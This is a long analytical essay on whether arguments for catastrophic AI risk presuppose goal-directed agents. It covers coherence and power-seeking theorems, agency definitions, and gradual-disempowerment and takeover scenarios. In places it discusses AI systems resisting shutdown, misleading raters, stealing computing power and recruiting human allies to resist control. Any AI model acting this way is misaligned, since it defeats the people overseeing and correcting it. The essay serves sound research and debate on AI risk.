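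Ngo thought technical researchers should concentrate on agents even if services came first and were much safer. For example, reducing a 50% risk from agents by a tenth would lower the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, while reducing a 5% risk from services by nine tenths would lower it by 4.5. He was less sure of this objection than of his others, and the argument assumes that the two kinds of research are about equally hard.

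## The case that risk arguments assume agency without showing it

Drexler's services would stay separate only if nothing pushed them towards becoming agents. Some writers on AI risk have thought that decision theory gives a reason to expect such a push. In their view, any sufficiently capable system will come to act as if it were maximising a utility function, whatever its designers intended, because otherwise it would keep losing things it values. If that were true, the agency premise would need little further support. Critics reply that this doesn't follow from the mathematics, and that without this argument the premise rests largely on a habit of picturing AI as a creature.

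### Money pumps

Suppose a system prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a pear, and a pear to an apple, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with a pear and $100. A trader gives it a banana for the pear and $1, then an apple for the banana and $1, then the pear back for the apple and $1. The system has its pear and $97 after this first round, and the pear and $1 after 33 rounds.

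Philosophers call this a money pump. As with the three services that voted on plans, no utility function over fruit can describe circular preferences. Omohundro and Yudkowsky used such arguments to predict how advanced AI would behave. They argued that a capable system wouldn't give away its resources for nothing, so its preferences would become consistent. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it would then act like an expected utility maximiser. People who argue this way call such results coherence theorems.

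Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that this establishes very little, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximises the function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. Yet the robot has no tendency to acquire anything. The same argument applies to the fruit trader. If its utility depends on the whole sequence of trades rather than on the fruit it ends up with, it may value going round in a circle enough to pay $3 for it.

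One could rule out such functions by requiring that utility depend on something like money or fruit. The argument then constrains behaviour, but only by assuming that the system has preferences about outcomes in the world, which is most of what it was meant to prove. Karnofsky made a similar point with his remark about fitting a utility function to Google Maps.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in a 2023 post, *There are no coherence theorems*. People had cited various theorems as proof that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose an option that is worse, by its own standards, than another available to it. Thornley went through them and found none with that conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, covers only agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, so it doesn't show what happens to an agent that violates them.

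Thornley concentrates on the completeness axiom, which requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. Imagine someone who can't rank a city job at $50,000 against a job by the sea, and still can't when the city salary drops to $49,900. If they had been indifferent at first, the $100 cut would make them prefer the job by the sea. This person can avoid exploitation by never taking an option worse than one they have already turned down. Without that rule, they might swap the $50,000 job for the one by the sea, and then swap that for the $49,900 job. With it, they would refuse the second swap. So nobody can exploit them for money, even though no utility function represents their preferences.

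This is a sound objection to the claim that capable systems must maximise utility, but it doesn't show that such systems would be harmless. An agent with a few gaps in its preferences could still pursue the rest ruthlessly. Carlsmith's version of the risk argument also doesn't depend on utility functions.

### The two meanings of "goal-directed"

Even a real pressure towards consistency might not produce a maximiser. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines an entity that prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers both to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it lowers its valuation of oranges to match pears, but the cycle of apples, bananas and pears remains. Grace guesses that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones but doesn't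 know, and theorems alone don't settle the question.

Her larger complaint is that the meaning of "goal-directed" changes partway through the risk argument. Customers will pay for systems that get things done, so companies will build systems that are goal-directed in that loose sense. But the conclusion that nearly any goal is deadly requires a system that takes every effective opportunity to advance its goal. Grace describes a range between the two. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees, and a better one also opens and closes the windows. A system at the far end buys research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire for the same purpose.

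Grace thinks many useful systems could sit well short of that end. A household robot might run on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", that together keep the house tidy. It would have no reason to look for strange new ways of tidying or to make itself more consistent. Companies might even favour such systems, since employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the firm's success in ways nobody foresaw. If maximisers tend to cause trouble for their owners, the most profitable level of goal-directedness is probably below the maximum. She still expects it to be higher than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

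The reflex robot is a good counterexample to the idea that usefulness requires maximisation, but it would be bad at any job with problems nobody had anticipated. Grace also sketched how the world might look if her objection held. In one sketch, demand is mostly for systems like GPT and the image generator DALL-E, which transform inputs without trying to bring anything about. Developers have since put great effort into selling agents, which is evidence against that sketch. In another, AI systems plan how to make Walmart profitable without ever trying to take over the world for Walmart's sake, which is compatible with the growth of the agent market.

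### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Most formal work on instrumental convergence assumes that AI will have goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why an intelligent system couldn't manage someone's finances or direct air traffic without wanting anything, calls this a fair concern, and sets it aside. The formal work still matters to the agency premise, because if almost every goal led to power-seeking, a goal that training produced by accident would be enough to cause trouble.

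Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *R*(*s*) is the reward in *s* itself, *V*\*(*s*) is the most the agent can collect starting from *s*, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average runs over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes any credit for where the agent already is, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

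Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average reward. If the agent can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, its current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

The theorems hold for other rewards too. Any set of rewards can be shuffled among the states in different ways. If the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state has more power than the second in at least as many of the possible shuffles as it has less. A companion theorem shows that, under certain conditions, moving towards the larger set of options is optimal in at least as many shuffles as moving towards the smaller.

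A small example shows why this worries people. An agent that cares about its long-run average reward can shut down for good, or stay on and settle in one of two rooms. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and staying on is best in four of them. With 99 rooms, staying on would be best in 99% of the assignments.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks this tells us little about what any AI will do. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has eight states and there are still two rooms, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 80% of the shuffles. The reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown would now predict that most agents enter Dreamland. Someone might object that a clever agent would see no real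 difference between Dreamland and being switched off, but if so, counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

Thorstad traces the problem to the shuffling of values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, he would commit a crime under many more shuffles of his values, but he would be no more likely to commit one in fact. He adds that wanting some power is very different from wanting enough to disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and even fewer want to rule the world.

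Thorstad is right that the theorems aren't enough on their own. Turner and colleagues made no claim about when AI might seek power on a large scale, and they left it to later work to extend their results from optimal behaviour to what systems learn in practice. A later chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), attempts this. Thorstad's optimism about training is less well supported. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can recognise what people would object to, but much weaker evidence about how a system would act if it had the means.

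Gallow gets a more mixed result. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires by assigning a number to every way the world might turn out. We know nothing about her desires, so he treats the numbers as independent random draws, symmetric around a common average. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options, even if one of them is seizing a power station.

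Biases appear when she has three or more options, including one towards options that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an option with a certain outcome is a single draw, while that of a coin flip between two outcomes is the average of two draws, which tends to lie nearer the middle. If the draws follow a normal distribution, the average's spread is 71% as wide as a single draw's. Options with a wider spread are more often the best, and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the three options have chances of 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen, instead of a third each.

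Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires and another towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources as such, and concludes that the biases support Bostrom's fears weakly at best. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Asked about an early step that opens up many later choices, Gallow replied that Sia would be drawn to it because more plans include it, and put off because its results are harder to predict. He had "no idea" which effect would be stronger.

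The weak point is the assumption that Sia's desires about one world are no guide to her desires about a similar one. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one. Resources are useful much more often for goals with that sort of structure than for goals made of independent random numbers. The random draws represent ignorance, as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains, and developers aren't completely ignorant of what they train a system to do. A convincing case for or against convergence would have to establish which goals training is likely to produce, and neither the theorems nor Gallow's propositions address that.

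### Drives and domestication

Independently of Drexler, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich also trace selfish drives to natural selection and compare AI to domestic animals. They argue that developers keep the systems that do what people want, as breeders did with dogs.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, complains that people use the word "goal" for two different things. Evolved creatures have drives that persist across contexts and belong to a self they try to preserve, while digital systems have narrow, context-dependent targets and no self. He draws a similar distinction for deception. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't know it is deceiving anything, but the genes for those markings spread when the deception works. A deployed language model's future doesn't depend on whether a user believes it, so Boudry says its falsehoods only look like deception.

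In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, three biologists and AI scholars warned about "evolvable AI", which might copy itself and evolve outside human control, and criticised Boudry and Friederich's more relaxed view. The journal then published a commentary by Boudry and a short reply. By Boudry's account, the reply argued that deception already emerges from training and that AI systems may soon use it to gain leverage over people. The three scholars also argued that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, because nobody will understand how they work inside, and appealed to the precautionary principle.

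Boudry answered that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by how they looked and behaved while knowing nothing about genetics. He thinks precaution also does harm, and blames it for delays to nuclear power and genetically modified rice. But he accepts that natural selection in the wild could eventually give AI autonomous drives, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

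The analogy is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to crave dominance because apes do. But it offers limited reassurance, because breeders get the traits they select for and whatever comes with them. Pug breeders selected for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Developers who reward models for answers that satisfy human raters may likewise get models that mislead raters, even though the models have no genes to spread. Boudry's claim that AI systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them also fits poorly with his admission that developers may not understand what they have selected.

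He writes that a language model will never do anything if nobody asks it anything. That is true of the model alone, but scaffolding, the software built around it, can keep calling it for as long as a task lasts. One of Boudry's readers pointed out that agents already pursue goals for perhaps an hour at a time, and that this period was doubling about every seven months. The reader added that a longer-running AI had been behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

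*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related objection to the idea of a "unitary optimizer", an agent whose one overriding goal determines everything else it pursues. It says that a language model picks its answers partly at random from plausible continuations, guided by the conversation so far. This is a fair description, but a system can choose partly at random at each step and still move in a steady direction overall. For example, a chess program that chose at random among its three best moves would still beat nearly everyone.

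### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on the study of how technologies spread to argue against treating AI as something like a separate species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both changed a great deal. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

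In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of new methods from the development of products and from people's decisions to adopt them. Each stage takes its own time, so they expect AI's largest effects to unfold over decades. As AI improves, they expect controlling it to make up a growing share of people's jobs. They call the essay a worldview and deliberately don't answer the literature on superintelligence point by point, so it offers an alternative to the agentic framing more than a refutation of it.

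*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that *AI as Normal Technology* infers from AI's gradual impacts that it is continuous with past technologies, and from that continuity that it is normal. It grants that some of the proposed policies may be right anyway. The objection seems correct as far as it goes. A technology can spread slowly and still be unlike any earlier one, and how fast hospitals adopt an AI system is no evidence about whether it pursues goals.

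By November 2026 the two had conceded more to their opponents on capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation, STABL, and take a position between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from change. They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They also see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

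Their main claim is still that people and organisations will change more slowly than AI does. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but new drugs have to go through clinical trials that take years. They want to reform such institutions as well as rely on them. They treat alignment as only one of many defences, and they consider society's ability to withstand and recover from harm the most neglected.

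Much of this would make sense even if some AI systems had goals of their own, and in that respect the 2026 position is stronger than the 2025 one. But bottlenecks work best on those who accept them. A drug company waits for a trial because it needs a regulator's permission to sell the drug, but an AI agent that had stolen computing power wouldn't wait for permission. In that case, the argument from bottlenecks holds only if something else slows the agent down.

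### Krier and Plan A

The charge of assuming agency came up again in July 2026, in response to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which had earlier published the forecast *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development by about ten years, and companies make their research methods public. Séb Krier, who works at Google, published nine objections. Most concerned economics and the power of the state, but the seventh was that the plan takes for granted a "Sand God" view of AI, in which systems have drives, are inherently misaligned, and inevitably take over. Krier said the question was whether capability must come "packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own", not how capable AI would become. He preferred Drexler's way of thinking.

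*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* asks how else anyone could talk about what AI systems do. It says people inside the leading AI companies routinely speak of their models' motivations because taking the intentional stance is "useful and predictive." The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. On the question of unitary entities, the response says that the project's scenario contains many AI systems with many different goals.

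Boudry thinks the project's members misread Krier on this last point, and he is probably right. Krier questioned the assumption that every AI system is a unified agent, and that assumption could still hold in a world with a thousand AI systems. The project's members hadn't simply assumed the answer, since they pointed to an earlier account of their reasoning about AI goals, but they also said they considered most of that account obsolete.

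Their point about prediction is stronger, but it supports less than they need. If an agent is fixing a software bug and a test fails, we can predict that it will try something else, and the easiest way to predict this is to describe the agent as having a goal. Drexler would agree. But it doesn't follow that the agent will resist being shut down next week, or that it will pursue the same goal in its next task. Those conclusions would require goal language to predict behaviour across tasks and over long periods, and the response gives no evidence that it does.

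### Wanting as a pattern of behaviour

Nate Soares has tried to supply the missing step. In a 2023 post he argued that a system's ability to complete long, difficult tasks goes together with "wanting" things, in a behavioural sense that doesn't imply feelings. Suppose an AI has to get a factory built. A supplier goes bankrupt, a permit arrives late, and a machine doesn't fit through the door. Nobody could have programmed a response to each of these in advance, so the AI has to notice that the project is off course and find another way to finish it. It keeps steering towards a working factory, which is what Soares means by "wanting", and an observer who knows only this about the AI can predict much of what it does.

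Yudkowsky and Soares built on this idea in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, argues that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that longer tasks require more initiative. Developers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one, because they train these systems without specifying how they work inside.

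This is a better defence of the agency premise than the money pump. It doesn't depend on a utility function or a survival instinct, so Thornley's and Boudry's objections mostly don't apply to it. It also explains why Grace's robot with its thousands of reflexes might lose out to something more flexible.

The argument from long tasks doesn't establish how far the wanting extends. The factory-building AI might steer very persistently towards a finished factory and then stop. In Drexler's scheme, many components would behave like this within their budgets and deadlines. The AI becomes dangerous if it treats its operators as it treats the bankrupt supplier, as an obstacle to get round. Training would have to teach it to overcome almost every obstacle but let its operators stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect present methods to do that reliably. Their critics see no reason why obeying a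 stop instruction should be harder to learn than the rest of the job, and the argument doesn't settle who is right.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow rejected the whole approach in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), his review of the book for the blog Computational Complexity. He thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of computation, which follows simple instructions and has no desires. Simple instructions can produce behaviour that nobody can work out from the code. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine for every program whether its output has a given non-trivial property. Fortnow warns against mistaking this difficulty for a sign of agency. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he writes, that is a property of its training.

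Soares could accept nearly all of this. A chess program is also a Turing machine following instructions, but its opponent will still do better by expecting it to defend its queen, wherever its goal-seeking came from. One of Fortnow's readers asked whether human brains do anything other than compute, since if they don't, computation can produce agents. Rice's theorem doesn't favour Fortnow either, because a developer who can't work out what a program will do also can't rule out that it will behave like an agent.

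Fortnow's review is more effective against a later step in the book. He says Yudkowsky and Soares first say that people can reason about AI as though it had wants, then treat a superintelligence as having preferences and acting in its own interest. An AI can steer towards a finished factory without acting in its own interest, so the book needs an argument that the first leads to the second. Fortnow worries less about hostile AI than about people using AI maliciously or trusting it when they shouldn't.

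## The case that catastrophe does not require AI agents

Both of Fortnow's worries would remain even if no AI ever had goals of its own. Some researchers argue that AI could cause a catastrophe through the people and institutions that use it. If so, the dispute about agency matters less than either side supposes. A person could use a capable tool to do great harm. Institutions could become so good at pursuing what they can measure that they neglect what matters. Or AI could replace people in so much work that economies and governments no longer need them.

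### People who misuse a tool

Someone who wants to kill many people or seize a country usually lacks the skill. They also need helpers, who may refuse or go to the police. An AI tool with expert knowledge could supply the skill and do much of the helpers' work.

Suppose one person in ten million would cause a mass disaster if they could. If 10,000 people have the necessary skill, the expected number with both the skill and the intent is 0.001. If a tool gives the skill to 100 million people, the expected number rises to 10, although nobody's intentions have changed. Karnofsky's safeguard of having a person read and approve the plan fails here, because that person wants the harm.

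Rulers can misuse AI too. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders or join a coup. Automated forces that simply obeyed would remove this check. Tool AI is attractive because it lacks independent goals, but that same trait would help a dictator.

Defenders can use the same tools, and developers can train those tools to refuse dangerous requests. Most attacks would also leave survivors who could rebuild. A dictatorship whose police never disobey might be harder to recover from, which makes it the more plausible way for misuse to do permanent damage.

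### Getting what can be measured

*What failure looks like*, a March 2019 LessWrong post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, rejects the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. Its first half describes a slower failure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because nobody can judge the attempts soon enough to learn from them. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of task by searching through far more strategies than people can.

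One of his examples is the difference between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a month, victims report 60% of them, and the mayor judges the police by the number of reports, which is 600. New patrols that prevent 100 crimes would lower that number to 540. A longer complaint form that cuts the reporting rate to 50% would lower it to 500 without preventing any crimes. A program that tests thousands of changes and keeps whichever lowers the number most would choose the form. The mayor would be pleased, and other cities might copy the form.

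Christiano feared that the same thing would happen across society. Companies would pursue profit in ways that no longer served customers, and human reasoning about the future would lose influence to systems shaped by trial and error.

Ngo objected to this in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*. He thought a police AI that planned to suppress evidence and overcame people's objections would be a misaligned agent of the familiar kind. Christiano replied that he had never meant to distinguish agents from other systems. He wrote that if everything that steers the future counts as an agent, then he was talking about agents, and he agreed that other systems weren't concerning. Ngo offered Facebook's news feed as something that steers people towards political polarisation without being an agent. Christiano thought it did so in roughly the way a toaster steers the world towards more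 toast.

So the post gives weaker support to the claim that catastrophe does not require agency than its first half suggests. Institutions can pursue bad measures using simple tools, as the police example shows, but Christiano was imagining systems that understand the world and adapt their behaviour to achieve specific goals.

The researcher Carl Shulman complained that readers came away thinking the story involved no robot armies. Christiano conceded that the first half was "misleading" because he expected a robot takeover soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year. Shulman doubted that the intermediate stage would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment and undo the damage, and that people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly everything.

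### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies and states currently depend on people. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Companies make what people want because people have money, which most of them earn by working. States need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, so they have a reason to educate citizens and grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence may do more to keep institutions serving people than visible forms of control such as voting and boycotts.

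States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, every state could be in a similar position. Culture has also depended on people, since an ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology after it had no human followers left.

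Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people account for $70 of the $100 spent in an economy. The economy grows tenfold to $1,000, while their spending doubles to $140. They are twice as rich but relatively disempowered, because their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 14% and companies have less reason to care what they want. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford food.

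Attempts to fix one institution can weaken people's influence over another. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The paper concludes that all this could happen "not by any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs" but because people and institutions would be following their local incentives.

### A firm that automates one department at a time

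Andrew Critch tells a similar story about companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It begins with software that only recommends business decisions. A furniture maker with 1,000 employees might go through it like this:

1. **Customer service.** An AI drafts replies to complaints, and staff approve them. After six months the staff are changing almost nothing, so the firm lets the AI send the replies and cuts 100 jobs.
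2. **Purchasing.** Another AI negotiates timber prices overnight. Suppliers whose staff reply in the morning lose orders, so they automate too.
3. **Management.** Software recommends shifts and budgets. Managers who overrule it get worse results on average, so the firm stops asking them.
4. **The board.** The directors approve large decisions once a month, while a rival's software makes them in an hour. The directors tell their own software to go ahead unless they object.

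Each step saves money, and each system does what the firm asked. The directors could reverse any step, but they would lose business to the rival. The former employees buy less furniture, so the firm sells more to other automated companies. The town now gets its taxes from the firm instead of wages, so its council has more reason to please the firm than to please the residents.

In Critch's story, many such companies trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from people. They eventually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. He varies whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether banks automate or the companies bypass them. The ending is the same because competition rewards whoever takes the next step. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue regardless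 of which people or machines carry it out. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop one member.

Critch wants developers to give AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside, and wants society to reduce the competitive pressure. He thinks both are probably necessary.

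By the last step, the furniture maker's systems are agents, but none needs a goal that outlasts its task, so Drexler's limited services could fill every role. A law requiring human approval would preserve some control, though it wouldn't save most of the jobs if a tool let one employee do the work of fifty.

### Whether people could reverse the process

Carlsmith's objection is that people could notice and correct harm from AI that seeks no power. A gradual process should give them years to do so. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, guesses that such outcomes are 10 times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. It asks why society couldn't deal with the problems as they appear. It also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

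In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that the paper he criticises includes only feedback loops that make matters worse, and leaves out the conflict and organised resistance that would counteract them. He expects serious upheaval before advanced AI arrives, because people will react to the prospect of it.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect those who resist to fall behind. A country that restricts AI gives up growth, and the more it gives up, the more its companies gain by evading the rules. Workers also lose the power to resist as they are replaced. The furniture maker's employees could have stopped production with a strike at the first step, when only 100 jobs were at stake. By the last step the damage is much clearer, but hardly anyone is left to strike. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest if people act on what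 they expect to happen, while they still have bargaining power.

Loyal AI might help people act together. In a comment on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors replied that even fully aligned personal representatives might fail to solve collective action problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each gains by defecting. The author imagined neighbouring states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a settlement or find cleverer ways to threaten each other. The author wasn't certain which, and thought the answer depended on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter. If they get easier, the furniture maker and its rival could agree to keep their directors involved.

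In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave a different reason why people might be unable to go back. People would have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, and it could stop them from undoing the changes. This explains why the loss would be permanent, but it brings systems that resist correction back into the argument.

### Ownership and votes

People would also keep their legal rights. Shareholders would still own the furniture maker and, if its AI managers were loyal, could tell them to spend the profits on whatever people needed. Citizens could vote to tax those profits.

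Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that ownership doesn't preserve power during rapid growth. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats didn't starve, so the comparison supports relative disempowerment much better than extinction. Extinction would also require people to lose the ability to buy or vote for the basic means of survival, which requires courts and governments to stop enforcing their claims. That could happen if machines ran both, but it is the least well-supported part of the scenario. Even without extinction, a permanent loss of control would probably count as an existential catastrophe.

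### Whether the firm has become the agent

Someone who thinks that catastrophe requires an agent could answer that the company is the agent in these stories. O'Reilly's *The alignment problem is not new* repeats the science fiction writer Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "slow AIs" and adds that people have given them an overriding command to increase profits. The furniture maker is certainly goal-directed, since it pursues profit.

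Critch avoids calling his processes agents because he thinks the word would cause confusion, though he sketches a definition for readers who want one. Whatever the processes are called, the goal would belong to the company, so evidence that language models have no goals wouldn't remove the danger. Drexler and Boudry's argument about selection is also less reassuring here, because markets select companies for survival even if developers don't select AI models for it.

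### Christiano in 2026

Christiano's recent warnings are about AI systems with goals. He has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and in November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he began by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as "AI systems pursuing goals, and those systems call the shots". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he put the risk for the next year alone at about one in ten. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that, in an interview the same month, he gave a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year without a slowdown.

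He still holds parts of the 2019 story. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that the most likely dangers arise in a world where very few people understand the most important domains. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes his lecture on how an AI resisting control could recruit human allies. He said an ordinary person wouldn't know whether the problem was the AI or a government or company abusing it. He therefore expects human conflict and reliance on AI to make a takeover easier, but he isn't predicting a catastrophe without goal-directed machines.

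### If machines had no goals

Carlsmith's estimate covers only power-seeking AI, so it would fall to zero if someone proved that AI systems would never pursue goals of their own. A dictator could still use obedient machines, and a company could still replace its staff with them. The proof also wouldn't show how likely those dangers are, because the case for gradual disempowerment rests mostly on scenarios and historical comparisons.

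The remedies would also change. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event, and predicts that much of the work of managing it will come after AI systems are built. Governments would have to manage how AI enters society and ensure that people who lost their jobs could still meet their needs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and measuring how much influence people still have. They think limits on AI's influence would mostly be temporary, because competition would keep giving companies and states reasons to evade them.

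## First point of difference: what counts as an agent

The people in this dispute have no shared test for what counts as an agent. Christiano and Ngo, for example, disagreed about whether Facebook's news feed steers people, and had no agreed way to settle it. A software company calls its product an agent if it finishes a job without waiting for approval. Karnofsky means a program that executes the best action instead of reporting it. Soares means a system that keeps steering towards a result when things go wrong. Two people using different definitions can therefore disagree about whether the same product is an agent and both be right.

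Computer science has no standard definition of an agent either. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven. The broadest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which includes a thermostat. A 1997 definition requires the system to act over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", which probably excludes the thermostat and arguably most AI products on sale. Other researchers have proposed tests for whether a particular system is an agent.

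### Whether talk of goals predicts the behaviour

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, an opponent traces the electric currents through the machine. From the design stance, the opponent reads the program and follows its instructions. From the intentional stance, the opponent expects the computer to make the best move, given its information and the goal of winning. The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for their own designers to predict from the code, so only the intentional stance was practical.

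In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) counts a system as an agent only if attributing goals to it gives predictions that people didn't already have. Otherwise, almost anything would seem to qualify. For example, we could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but everyone already knew that it would stay.

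Many systems still pass this test, including clams. If passing it is enough to be an "agent", the agency premise is nearly certain, but it no longer gives much reason to expect a struggle for power. For example, a chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, but it has never tried to stop anyone from closing it.

According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), if it is useful to describe a system as having goals, that is good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent. The paper also notes that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts, which is a reason to doubt that it is one. For the risk argument, this inconsistency matters more than whether the system's beliefs and desires are real, because a system whose goals change between conversations can't easily carry out a long plan.

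### Comparing an agent model with a device model

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. A device model describes a system by a rule that links inputs to outputs. An agent model describes it by a goal and assumes that it usually takes the best action for that goal. The observer starts by giving each kind of model a 50% chance, watches the system, and applies Bayes' rule:

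P(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

*A* is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent models, averaged over the possible goals. *D* is the same average for the device models.

In an example with invented numbers, a warehouse robot turns right, left, left and right at four junctions. The observer thinks it might be heading for its charger or for the exit, and that it would take the shorter way 90% of the time. All four turns were the shorter way to the charger, so the probability of those turns if the robot was heading there is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. Only one was the shorter way to the exit, so for that goal the probability is 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0009. The average of the two, *A*, is 0.3285. The observer also considers two simple rules, "always turn right" and "always turn left", each with a 10% error rate. Both give the turns a probability of 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.0081, so *D* is 0.0081. The probability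 that the robot is an agent is 0.3285/(0.3285 + 0.0081), or 98%.

The observer then notices a painted line on the floor that turns right, left, left and right. A third rule, "follow the line", gives the behaviour a probability of 0.6561. This raises *D*, the average over the three rules, to 0.2241 and lowers the probability that the robot is an agent to 59%, even though the robot has done nothing new.

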